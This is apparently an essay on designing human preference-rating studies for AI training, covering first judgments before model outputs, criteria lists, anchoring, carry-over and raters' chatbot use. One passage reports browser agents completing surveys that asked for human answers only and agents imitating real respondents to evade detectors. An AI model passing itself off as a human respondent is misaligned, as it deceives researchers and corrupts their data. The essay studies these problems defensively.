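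Merging lists creates a different problem, because it can remove the judgments the team hoped to learn about. In *RubricBench*, the senior reviewer kept only criteria with consensus and removed subjective ones. That makes sense for a request to plan a walking tour for elderly visitors, where anyone can see the need for rest breaks. But if one rater in five thinks the father's faith should shape the reply, the same rule would delete that criterion.

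### Can a model write the list instead?

Zhu and Lazar give the strongest reason to doubt that people need to write criteria. They had models write lists for 100 of the dilemmas, and the lists from three leading models of the time captured 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' lists. In the 100 dilemmas where the experts seemed to have most to add, the counts work out to about two expert criteria per dilemma missing from a given model's list, and about five model criteria missing from the experts' list.

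The measure may be generous, because even a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, captured 81%. This suggests that a long and fairly generic list can match most of what an expert writes. But the same three leading models covered only 68% to 72% of the experts' criteria when they wrote ordinary answers to the dilemmas. Raters see ordinary answers, so the candidates may leave out considerations that the model could list on request.

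*RubricBench*, by contrast, found that automatic judges were 27 percentage points more accurate at picking the better of two answers when they used human criteria than when they used model-written ones. The prompts were mostly about coding, science and general chat, and the pairs were deliberately hard, often with a worse answer that was longer or better formatted. Most human lists had only four to six items. Both results could hold if models are good at listing everything that might matter and people are better at picking out what does. A team that wants broad coverage can therefore get it easily from a model. It should ask raters for a short, weighted list, since their priorities are what a model is least able to supply.

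### A full answer

The rater's own reply to the daughter might read:

> If it upsets him every time, stop correcting him. When he asks where she is, try "You're thinking about Mum. What do you miss?" and get the photos out. If he asks you straight out whether she has died, don't deny it. Agree on this with whoever else visits, so he doesn't hear different stories.

Only this option records an answer that neither candidate offered, so it is the best way to find out which answers are missing from the set of candidates. It also reveals, as the shorter entries did not, that both candidates assume the daughter is the only person who talks to him. The rater probably would not have listed his other visitors as a consideration. She thought of them because she had to work out what would actually happen.

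Her reply also shows that by setting the slider to 30, she meant she would tell him the truth if he asked directly but would not volunteer it. A team can check how far the candidates depart from her reply, give it to a model as an example to imitate, or add it as another candidate.

A full answer takes time to write, and it measures writing skill as well as judgment. Chiu and colleagues had experts write a weak, a middling and a strong argument of about 500 words for the same conclusion, and the three versions received significantly different scores. A rater with good judgment and clumsy prose could likewise lose a comparison because of her writing. A team that wants to measure her judgment should therefore extract the advice from her answer before comparing it with anything, and ask her to confirm that the extract is fair.

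Omissions from a full answer are also hard to interpret. In the reply above, the rater left out what the daughter can bear, although she had listed it among her three considerations. Zhu and Lazar found a similar gap between the considerations models list and the answers they write. A team that wants to know what raters care about should therefore also ask them directly.

The order of the steps matters too. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), people compared two summaries, wrote feedback on one, and only then wrote an ideal summary. This order works well for getting an improved summary, but it cannot show what the writer would have written without reading the other two.

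### When raters find their criteria by reading

A serious objection to all four options, and most of all to lists of criteria, is that people often discover what they want from an answer only by reading some. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this when nine professionals used a tool to check the output of a model that was supposed to pick out well-known people and things from tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the output, but grading it changed their criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing any criteria.

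If this is right, a rater's first list partly reflects what she failed to foresee, and holding her to it would make her final judgment worse. More time may not solve the problem. Shankar and colleagues argue that criteria may never settle, because they depend on the specific outputs people see. They compare this to courts refining a legal standard as new cases arrive.

The study is weaker evidence against the rater-first approach than it seems. Participants typically began by glancing over a table of outputs, and most then started from criteria that a model had suggested. Only one wrote a criterion before asking for suggestions. The experiment shows that criteria change as people read outputs, but it does not test how good people's criteria are when they write them before reading any outputs. The task was also very different from judging a moral question, on which raters may have more settled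 views.

There were two kinds of drift, and a rater-first form should treat them differently. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. A rater who does this has usually learned something from the output. For example, a rater reading candidate B may notice that "she will be back later" could leave the father waiting at the window all afternoon. That is a real fault in the answer, and few people would think of it in advance.

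The same five participants also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model tended to do. Two of them had required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun. After seeing its output, they wanted to require this only of most items. They may have realised that the original rule was too strict, but anchoring could also lead raters to relax a standard until the model can meet it.

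Raters should be able to add criteria after the reveal, as long as they mark them as late and leave the original wording unchanged. A rater who wants to soften a criterion enters the softer version as a late criterion, so both stay on record. She should also note which candidate prompted the late criterion and check both candidates against it. Otherwise, she could use it to justify a choice she has already made.

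In the daughter's case, the rater adds "Gives him something to wait for that will never happen", with a weight of −2. The early criteria had tied the two candidates at 0.2. The late criterion lowers B's score to 0 and leaves A's unchanged, so the team can see that the rater's preference for A depends entirely on something she noticed while reading. The team can then show the late criterion on its own to raters who have not seen the candidates. If they agree that false hope is a fault, the objection does not depend on having read candidate B.

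Work on training suggests that late criteria are worth having. Rezaei and colleagues began with human-written lists, then had a model compare pairs of answers during training and turn the differences into new criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over the fixed lists. They note that people who write criteria in advance tend to describe good answers and pay less attention to faults. They also prove that the possible error in the training signal grows with the total weight of the missing criteria, because leaving out a criterion of weight *w* changes the numerator of the score by at most the absolute value of *w*. But a model found the late criteria in that study, so the study does not show that raters would find equally good ones.

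### Matching the option to the purpose

A team can also combine options. For example, it could ask every rater for a verdict and two considerations, and ask for full answers on a small sample of prompts.

| Purpose | What to ask for | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how opinion divides before anyone reads a candidate | Verdict with confidence | Include "neither" and "no view" |
| Detect movement toward a candidate's verdict | Verdict with confidence, before and after the reveal | Repeat some prompts to measure random change |
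| Find considerations that the candidates leave out | Two or three considerations | Ask for points specific to the prompt |
| Score or train on single answers | Short list of weighted criteria | Remove criteria that only one line of argument would meet, and mark late ones |
| Find advice that no candidate gives | Full answer | Separate the advice from the quality of the writing |

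## Running the session and keeping first judgments independent

Once a team has decided what raters will write before seeing the model outputs, it has to make sure they write it without help from a model. Software can hide the outputs for the current prompt. It can do less about the influence of outputs raters read on earlier prompts, and very little to stop them from using a chatbot in another window.

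For the daughter's question, one item would run like this:

1. The rater reads the question alone. The page contains no candidates, not even hidden ones, because a curious rater can open a page's source code.
2. She enters her first judgment, here a slider setting of 30, a confidence of 2 out of 5 and her considerations, or chooses "no view".
3. She confirms, and the server stores the entry with the time. She can't edit it afterwards.
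4. The software sends the candidates in random order, without naming the model behind either.
5. She gives her final judgment by setting the slider again, choosing A, B or "neither", and adding any late criteria.
6. The form shows her two judgments together and asks for one line on why she changed her verdict or kept it.

The "no view" option has to come before the reveal because fewer people will use it afterwards. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), advice sharply reduced how often people declined to answer, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for accuracy. If a rater has no view before the reveal and a firm one after it, some of that view probably came from the candidates.

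The random order guards against anchoring on whichever answer comes first, which Xu and colleagues observed. The evidence for hiding the source is mixed. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had people judge whether 12 faces looked sad or happy on average, then showed them another answer and let them switch. When an AI disagreed, people switched 33% of the time, but 17% when they believed the AI was a person. When another person disagreed, they switched 11% of the time, but 32% when they believed that person was an AI. Wolff and Schroeder and colleagues found little effect from such labels, perhaps because people expect a machine to beat them at averaging faces but not at judging morals or conversations. Hiding the source takes almost no effort, so a team may as well do it.

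### One pool or two, at once or later

In the procedure above, the same rater judges before and after the reveal. A team could instead have one pool of raters judge the prompt alone and another judge it after reading the candidates. Raters who see the candidates have no earlier answer to defend, and raters who judge only prompts never see candidates that could influence their later work. But the team learns only how much the average judgment differs between the pools, not which raters would have changed their judgment or why.

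Separate pools also need more people. Let *s*² be the variance of slider settings and *ρ* the correlation between a rater's first and final settings. If *n* raters judge twice, the variance of their average change is

$$\frac{2s^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

With two separate pools of *n* raters each, the variance of the difference between their mean ratings is 2*s*²/*n*. If the correlation *ρ* between a rater's first and second judgments is 0.7, each pool would need about 3.3 times as many raters to match the precision of having the same raters judge twice. A reasonable compromise is to have most raters judge twice and keep a small pool that never sees the model outputs.

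Changes in raters' judgments are easier to interpret if the reveal comes immediately after the first judgment. After a day or a week, some raters will have changed their minds for unrelated reasons, and others will set the slider differently without having changed their minds. A delay might weaken a rater's attachment to her first answer, but nobody seems to have tested this with preference raters. A team that uses a delay should also have the same raters judge some prompts twice without any reveal, to measure how much judgments change anyway.

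It is also unclear whether the rater should see her own answer while she compares the candidates. If she can see it, she may just pick the candidate that most resembles it, but otherwise she may misremember what she wrote. Wu's raters rarely noticed that someone had swapped their choice, which suggests that this second risk is real. Hiding her answer during the comparison and showing it afterwards, as in step 6, seems best, because she then compares the candidates on their merits and still has both judgments in front of her when she explains the change.

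### Making disagreement as easy as agreement

If step 6 asked for a reason only when the verdict changed, changing a verdict would take more work than keeping it. An experiment by Beck and colleagues shows how people respond to such a difference in effort. Its 2,784 participants checked emissions figures that they believed an AI had taken from company reports. Everyone could mark a figure as correct or incorrect, but half also had to type the right figure whenever they chose "incorrect".

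The people with the extra work marked fewer figures as incorrect and missed more of the AI's errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and there was no difference in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. On the daughter's question, a team could not tell whether the disagreements lost to extra work would have been mistakes.

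The form should ask for a reason whether or not the rater changed their verdict, either on every item or on a random selection. If only raters who changed their verdict had to explain themselves, fewer would change it, and committing to a judgment first would seem to protect them from the model's influence more than it does. In the study by Tao and colleagues, students had to justify both acceptances and rejections.

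The "Neither" option needs the same care. If raters who choose it must write a better answer, while those who choose A or B do not, they will learn to pick A or B. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those it rejects. This split is less necessary in a rater-first form, because a rater who rejects both candidates has already recorded something about what she wanted. The "No view" option has the opposite problem, since it lets raters skip the first judgment quickly. A team can make the effort more equal by asking raters who choose it for one consideration that makes the question hard.

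### When earlier reveals shape later first judgments

Locking a rater's first judgment before she sees the candidates for that prompt keeps those candidates from influencing it. Candidates from earlier prompts can still influence it, which is called carry-over. By her thirtieth item, a rater has read about sixty model answers. If most of them weighed autonomy against well-being, she may start listing autonomy in her first judgments.

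Glickman and Sharot measured how an AI's answers carried over into raters' later judgments, even though raters always answered first. They trained the AI on slightly biased human answers, and it labeled 65% of the sets of faces "more sad" though only half were. Before seeing its answers, 50 participants chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 sets in six blocks. For each set, they answered, saw the AI's answer and decided whether to switch. Their first answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the opening block and 61.4% in the last. A group that saw other people's answers did not drift in this way, though those answers were also less biased than the AI's.

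Participants were poor judges of this influence. In a related task, they estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. A biased algorithm shifted their own estimates by as much as an accurate one improved them, but they said the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking raters in a survey whether the candidates affect their first judgments would therefore miss much of the problem.

Moral prompts may produce less drift than faces that appear for half a second, because raters bring firmer views to them and see far fewer in a day. But a rater who drifts on a moral prompt has no correct answer to check herself against. No published experiment seems to show how many reveals a preference rater can see before her first judgments change. Raters in the faces task didn't drift in the opening block, which suggests that a short trial could miss the effect.

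One remedy is to collect all the first judgments in a session before showing any model outputs. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested the effect of order with a simple task. People decided whether a made-up tissue sample was diseased by checking which of two colours was more common. An AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong on one type. People working without advice misjudged 7% of that type if they had not yet received any, but 33% if they had already completed a block with it. Those who had received advice also tended to follow the AI's bias on evenly split samples that it had never advised them on.

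Once people who had started alone began to see the AI's advice, they misjudged 37% of the samples on which it was wrong, the same rate as people who had advice from the start. Practice in judging alone evidently did not protect them. This did not test whether committing to an answer first helps, because they had not recorded their own answers for those samples before seeing the advice.

A rater working in a block of ten prompts writes all ten first judgments before seeing any candidates, so she has to reread each prompt when its turn comes, and some of her views will have shifted by then. If the items are interleaved, she sees each prompt's candidates right after her first judgment of it. The prompt is still fresh, but the candidates she has seen can influence all her later first judgments. Blocks of about ten prompts are a sensible default when the first judgments are the data being collected.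 They protect first judgments only within one session, because a rater who returns for another session has already read the earlier candidates.

A team can look for drift by measuring how close first judgments come to the model's usual view. It has the model answer each prompt many times, places each answer on the same slider as the raters' verdicts, and takes the average. Let *G* be the average distance between raters' first judgments and the model's position. If prompts come in random order, early and late ones should be equally contentious on average. The drift is then

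$$D = (G_{\text{early}} - G_{\text{late}})_{\text{reveals}} - (G_{\text{early}} - G_{\text{late}})_{\text{no reveals}}$$

Suppose the distance falls from 30 points to 22 among raters who see reveals, and from 30 to 27 in the pool that never does. The drift is 8 − 3 = 5 points. Without the second pool, the team would have attributed all 8 points to the candidates. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of comparison because people also change through practice and time, so a simple before-and-after difference can't isolate the effect of the AI. In the faces experiment, for example, participants' slight lean toward "more sad" disappeared with practice before they had any contact with the AI.

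If items are interleaved, drift should gradually reduce the distance over the session. If they are in blocks, the distance should stay level across the first judgments within a session and drop between sessions. A team without sliders can instead track the share of each rater's considerations that also appear in the model's usual answers.

Carry-over can also reduce a rater's effort. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading problems, about half of them with help from an AI. When everyone then worked alone, those who had used the AI solved 76% of the problems, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped more. A rater who knows that she will soon see two finished answers might likewise put less effort into her own. Her lists would get shorter and she would answer "no view" more often, but her verdicts might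 not move toward the model's.

Conversation between raters and designers can also make first judgments less independent. Coyne notes that an early Anthropic project kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which diluted the raters' judgments with the designers' own. A team can keep such a channel for technical questions and discuss each prompt only after everyone has finished it.

### First judgments written by a chatbot

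A rater who has a chatbot write her first judgment sees model output before forming her own view. That judgment is already close to the candidate outputs, so she hardly changes it after seeing them. The protocol then appears to have worked, because the candidates seem to have had little influence on her.

Estimates of how common this is vary widely. In 2023, Veselovsky and coauthors estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used a language model to summarise text. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025 and flagged 84% of participants on Mechanical Turk, but only 8% on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. Across all three versions of the Prolific survey, the study flagged 5 of 150 people.

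Other recent figures fall in between. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) used a language model as a detector and classed about 31% of responses in studies since 2022 as AI-generated, but such detectors are unreliable on short answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. The share of people who admit to the practice is a poor guide to the share of answers affected. The rate depends heavily on the platform, and a team that recruits and trains its own raters will have to measure its own rate.

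Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed chatbot-written answers. The proportion was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who may have been better at noticing them. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in the survey.

The most useful check in Xu and Malkin's study was a log of copying and pasting. They flagged people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, people who pasted as many times as there were open questions, and people who admitted using AI. They had no independent proof of who had used a chatbot, and the log would miss anyone who retyped its answer. The log could also wrongly flag an honest rater who drafts in another program, so the instructions should ask raters to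 write in the form.

Speed is a poor signal of chatbot use, although 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot-written answers relied on it. The people Xu and Malkin flagged took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, but the difference was not significant. Flagged answers to an open question about handling drone data had a median of four themes and 31 words, compared with one theme and 12 words for the others, so a team that rewards long lists of considerations would favour chatbot users. The team also should not discard a first judgment just because it resembles a model's answer. Some people hold the views that models express, and removing their judgments would bias the data against those views.

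Blocking paste worked badly on Mechanical Turk, where at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a chatbot and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. On Prolific, the number of people flagged fell from four to none among 50 when a polite request not to use AI was added, but that sample is too small to establish an effect. The request is still easy to include, and so is a question at the end asking whether the rater used AI, with a promise that the answer won't affect her pay.

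Both measures also had some effect on browser agents, which operate web pages on a user's behalf. Xu and Malkin tested three in February 2026. When the survey asked for human answers only, Google's and Anthropic's agents refused every time, and Perplexity's completed 7 of 30 attempts. Across all the surveys they completed, Perplexity's and Anthropic's agents nearly always disclosed that an AI had filled in the answers. Newer agents may behave differently, especially when a user tells them to lie.

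Software that analyses the text is worst at detecting the most careful cheating. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) scored detectors on the same scale as the readers in the ultrasound study, where guessing gives 0.5. The best detectors scored 0.79 to 0.93 on answers a model had written from the question alone. Scores were mostly between 0.55 and 0.74 on answers that people had written and a model had polished. Most detectors did little better or worse than guessing against agents that imitated one real respondent throughout a survey.

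Examining a respondent's answers together improved detection. People skip optional questions, sometimes reply in two words, and vary the length of their answers more than the agents did. By combining four such cues, Wang and colleagues raised the average score against these agents from 0.61 to 0.75. With the threshold set to flag 5% of real people by mistake, this method caught 28% of the agents. If 80 of 1,000 raters used such an agent, the method would catch about 22 of them and wrongly flag 46 honest raters, so about two-thirds of the flags would be false.

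A flag like that is a reason to set the answers aside and ask the rater to talk through one or two of them, but not to refuse payment. A team can also have a small group write first judgments under supervision, or in a locked browser like those universities use for exams, and compare the results with those of similar raters working at home. A large difference would suggest a problem, even if the team could not tell which raters had caused it.

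Collecting a rater's judgment first keeps it independent of the candidates in the session, but no session design can remove the influence of her earlier conversations with an AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyse an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which a personalised AI dialogue corrected people's misconceptions about psychology. Two months later, people who had this dialogue still held fewer misconceptions than people who had a neutral one. These were factual beliefs, and changes in moral views may last longer or fade sooner. If the rater discussed her uncle's dementia with a chatbot at the time, its advice may still influence what she thinks.

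A team could ask raters at sign-up how often they discuss personal or moral questions with chatbots, and compare frequent users with others. Excluding frequent users would be a mistake if the aim is to learn what the public thinks, because they are part of the public. But their errors may be more alike than those of other raters.

### What to record for each item

Most of these checks are impossible to add later, because they depend on details that ordinary rating software throws away.

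| What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Rater, date and exact wording of the prompt | Comparing a rater's answers to repeated prompts |
| Number of reveals the rater has already seen, today and in total | Detecting carry-over |
| First judgment as locked, with time taken | Measuring movement and effort |
| Paste log and the rater's statement about AI use | Finding chatbot-written answers |
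| Full text of the candidates, their sources and the order on screen | Measuring pull toward a candidate or a position |
| Final judgment, including "neither", with time taken | Training and measuring movement |
| Late criteria and the candidate that prompted each | Separating new standards from original ones |
| Reason for changing or keeping the verdict | Checking any factual claim |
| Exact question and the role the rater had | Deciding which judgment to use |

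Raters should know about the logging before they start, as participants in the drone survey did. The question should be worded the same way before and after the reveal. If the first question is what the daughter should do and the later one is which advice is kinder, a rater may answer differently because the question changed.

### Which judgment should train the model

The choice between first and final judgments depends on whether raters are there to extend the designers' judgment, give evidence or exercise authority. Coyne does not discuss this choice, but each role suggests an answer. First judgments can't train an ordinary reward model directly, but they can supply criteria for scoring candidate outputs or help a team decide how much weight to give each final choice.

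When raters extend the designers' judgment, the designers should use the raters' final judgments, because they want to know which candidate they would have picked themselves. The question should make this role clear, for instance by asking which answer best fits company policy.

When judgments are used as evidence about facts, a changed judgment should count in full if the rater cites a claim the team can confirm, and count for less otherwise. When they are used as evidence of what a community thinks, the first judgments are the better source. Coyne argues that majority labels are inappropriate for this second use. If 60% of raters would allow the daughter to lie, the training data should preserve that proportion.

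Respecting a rater's authority means letting her final judgment stand, provided that she could reject both candidates and saw her first judgment before confirming. Authority also requires independence, which might seem to favour the first judgment, but replacing her considered decision with an earlier one would overrule her. Legislators' final votes count even if they changed their minds during the debate. If a rater is unsure, the form can ask which judgment she wants to count.

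Some teams will decide that first judgments are not worth collecting. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two people checked a model's labels for the emotions that 40 Polish texts might evoke. They agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When the team hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so the team showed the labels again for another 160 texts. This is defensible for a quick check on a model's labels, though two people are too few to rule out anchoring. It would be riskier for a decision about the daughter's question, because an agreement score can stay almost level even when the few raters with an unusual view give it up.

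## Adding human-written answers to the comparison

A rater's first judgment can show that she wanted something neither model answer offers, but in the comparison she can only pick one of them or reject both. A team can give her another option by including a human-written answer. The example here, candidate C, is the full answer that the rater wrote for the daughter. It advises the daughter to stop correcting him and ask what he misses, but not to deny the death if he asks outright.

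### Candidate or reference

A team can use C as a third candidate for other raters to rank against A and B without knowing who wrote it. The team can also use C as a reference, which raters see beside A and B as a guide but cannot choose.

The same human-written answer cannot be both the reference raters check against and one of the answers they rate. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) describes how this worked at WMT, a yearly competition between translation systems. Where raters checked translations against the original text, the human translation could compete with the machines. In the German-to-English contest, raters checked translations against the human translation, so the organisers needed a second human translation to compete.

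A human-written answer, C, gives raters another option only if it is a candidate they can choose. If they prefer C to A, the data will include that preference, and a reward model can learn from it. If C is only a reference, it can remind a rater of a consideration she had missed, and it may change whether she picks A or B. But even if she notices that both ignore the father's loneliness, the data will show only which one she picked and will contain no advice that addresses it.

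### What one human answer can teach a reward model

A small example shows both the value and the risk of including C as a candidate. Suppose a reward model scores an answer on only two features. Let *f*₁ be 1 if the answer suggests finding out why the father is asking, and 0 otherwise. Let *f*₂ be 1 if the answer has the assistant's usual polish, and 0 if it reads like something a person typed. The score is *r* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂.

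| Answer | Finds out why he asks (*f*₁) | Usual polish (*f*₂) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (model) | 0 | 1 | *w*₂ |
| B (model) | 0 | 1 | *w*₂ |
| C (human) | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ |
| D (C's advice in the assistant's style) | 1 | 1 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ |

Comparing A with B gives no information about either weight. C differs from A in both features, so the gap between their scores is

$$r_C - r_A = w_1 - w_2$$

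If raters pick C 73% of the time, the gap is 1. That fits *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0 just as well as it fits *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = 2. The team learns that raters prefer C, but not whether they like its advice or its style.

The ambiguity is more harmful when C loses. Suppose raters pick A 73% of the time because C looks hasty. The gap is now −1. If training starts with both weights at zero and uses only this pair, it moves them by equal amounts in opposite directions, to *w*₁ = −0.5 and *w*₂ = 0.5. The reward model now penalises the suggestion to find out why he is asking, although the raters may have liked it. Given two otherwise identical answers, it predicts that raters will pick the one with the suggestion only 38% of the time.

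Candidate D resolves the ambiguity. If raters prefer D to A 73% of the time, *w*₁ must be 1, and the result for C then implies that *w*₂ is 2. The raters liked the advice but liked the polish more. Their choices between A and C have not changed, but the reward model now gives the suggestion a positive weight.

If a human answer loses to a model answer that gives the same advice, the comparison teaches only that human style loses, because style is their only difference. Training also attributes most of the losses to style when all the human answers in a dataset share a style but give different advice, because the style difference appears in every pair and any one piece of advice appears in only a few.

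A penalty on plain writing does less harm than a penalty on good advice. When the developer later trains the assistant, the reward model scores only the assistant's own answers, so *w*₂ cancels if they are equally polished. But polish is a matter of degree, so a large *w*₂ encourages the assistant to add more.

### How human answers fare against model answers

Some teams replace raters with language models, which may judge human answers unfairly. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 438 prompts with human-written answers. They showed people 1,752 pairs of model answers to these prompts, without the human answers, and had them choose between the answers in each pair. Four judge models then made the same choices, with and without the human answer as a reference.

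With the reference, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 59.4% to 62.6%. A large Llama model's agreement rose from 66.2% to 67.9%, slightly above the 67.0% agreement among people. The smallest judge's agreement fell from 58.7% to 56.8%. References written by people helped more than those written by GPT-4 Turbo.

The benefit depended on the task. The large Llama model's agreement rose from 64.8% to 73.0% on questions about a supplied text, but fell from 65.3% to 62.5% on brainstorming, where many different answers can be good. The daughter's question is more like brainstorming.

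When Lyu and colleagues entered the human answers as candidates, all four judge models strongly preferred the model answers. The researchers suspect that the judges favoured the models' style and suggest that people might prefer the human answers, but they did not test this. Newer judges may behave differently. A team should check its own judge model before letting it decide whether human answers win.

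People do not reliably prefer human writing either. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), raters scored summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four models and from human sources. The human texts ranked third of the five among raters who gave only an overall score. Among raters who also checked each text for errors, they ranked last, though only by 0.01 points on a five-point scale.

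More recently, *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) paired AI answers with posts from Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. For each of 134 pairs, 100 people recruited at a university said which answer looked more human-written and which they would prefer to like or endorse. The majority judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of pairs but preferred it in 60.4% (95% confidence interval 52.0% to 68.3%). These figures imply that in 74 of the 134 pairs, the majority correctly identified the human answer but preferred the AI answer.

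Both questions appeared on the same page, so thinking about authorship may have affected people's preferences. The human answers were also ordinary forum posts that nobody had written for the test, and such posts may be weak competitors. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated Reddit replies tagged as coming from physicians far below AI answers. At least 45% of the ratings of the Reddit replies were negative on nine of the ten qualities assessed, and the AI answers did significantly better on all of them except the use of references.

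Raters can prefer human answers even when they know which answers came from a model. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT at answering real questions about medicines, and their answers were shorter, with a median of 77 words against ChatGPT's 186. Evaluators at three levels of expertise recognised the chatbot's answers in at least 69 of 70 cases, so removing the names from the answers does not make a comparison blind.

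### Professionals against models

OpenAI ran a more careful comparison of professional work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on their own work, along with the finished product. Other experts in the same occupations then ranked unlabelled human and model work on 220 of these tasks and explained their choices, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, won or tied against the professionals 47.6% of the time. Models have improved considerably since then, so the professionals would probably win less often today.

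Two experts agreed on the ranking only 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine GPT-5 work that had lost, about 23% of the new ratings favored the model's version. One rater's choice is therefore weak evidence that a human answer is better or worse, even when the rater is an expert who spent an hour on the comparison.

The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style. Claude's answers were often in the first person, and Grok's occasionally included its name. Presentation also affected the results. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work, mostly for formatting faults, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

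HealthBench, the test of medical conversations mentioned earlier, compared doctors who wrote answers unaided with doctors who were given a model's answer to improve. The unaided doctors scored lowest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Doctors' edits improved answers from September 2024 models, but by April 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors. GPT-4.1 did the scoring, although it agreed with doctors about as closely as they agreed with one another. The format may also have favoured the models, because doctors do not usually write chat-style answers.

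Although doctors who edited model answers scored higher, giving writers a model draft would defeat the purpose of collecting human-written answers, because the result would mostly be the model's answer. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who received model drafts of replies to patients edited only 34 of the 144 drafts. They made 39 deletions but added new content to only 14 answers. One doctor said that such drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

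All these comparisons deal with health, office work or general forum questions, so they are only a rough guide to how C would do. The moral part of the advice has no answer key, so a rater comparing C with A may rely more on how each sounds.

### Can a reference become an anchor?

Raters don't rank a reference against the candidates, so its plain style matters less. But they may reward whichever candidate resembles it. Translation researchers have argued about this for years, because a rater who cannot read the original text has to judge a machine's translation against a human one.

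In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) had 20 people score the same 100 machine translations from Chinese. They divided the raters into four groups of five and gave each group a different professional translation as its reference. The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74 on a five-point scale. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.197 between raters with the same reference and 0.163 between raters with different ones.

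One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you". Raters given the reference "But all this is beyond your control" scored it 3.4 on average, while those given "However, you cannot choose yourself" scored it 2.0. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias raters, but they had deliberately picked sentences for which the machine translation resembled some references much more than others.

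Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reanalysed the data and found that the original confidence intervals were too narrow and that the corrected intervals for the two agreement figures overlapped. The researchers also pointed out that individual raters with the same reference differed by as much as 0.97 in their average scores, more than the 0.76 difference between the groups. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because averages of five raters should vary less than half as much as single raters do.

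Ma and colleagues then had professional translators correct each machine translation, using the original text. Other people scored the machine's version twice, once against this correction and once against an ordinary reference. A correction differs from the machine's version only where that version is wrong, so scoring against it should not penalise a good translation for its wording. If scoring against the ordinary reference did, some translations would score well against their corrections and badly against the reference.

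The two sets of scores mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.885 for the Chinese sentences and 0.854 for 70 sentences translated from English into Spanish. The one clear disagreement among the Chinese sentences came from a mistake in the reference. A later study, *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019), found a correlation of 0.90 between scores that used the original text and scores that used a reference, although the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 0.98.

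Both sides could be partly right. A reference may make raters harsher or more lenient overall without much changing which translations they rate higher. A preference comparison depends only on which candidate is rated higher, so a general shift wouldn't affect it. The translation evidence is therefore fairly reassuring if the reference is good. Good references are getting harder to provide, since *REBEAL* (2026) reports that human references are no longer the best translations.

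A rater judging answers to the daughter's question could easily start to treat the candidate closest to C as the best one, although C is one person's view of what a daughter owes her father. The risk is smaller in translation, because a translator has to keep the meaning of the original, which limits how far good translations can differ. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) argues that a judge should treat a reference as auxiliary evidence and the original text as the main standard. On a moral prompt, the nearest equivalent of the original is the prompt together with the rater's own first judgment.

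A team that uses references should therefore show them only after the rater has locked her first judgment, and describe each as one person's answer. Showing two references that disagree is better than showing one. The team can also give different raters different references, so that any remaining influence does not bias all raters in the same direction.

### Who writes, and how to match the answers

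The team should choose writers according to what it wants to learn. To get better advice about dementia, it should ask people who have cared for someone with the condition. To represent what the public would say, it should draw writers from the public, including people with minority views. Writers should work from the prompt alone, with as much time and as many reference works as they like, but no AI. Checking for chatbot use matters even more here than for first judgments, because every rater may see the same chatbot-written "human" answer.

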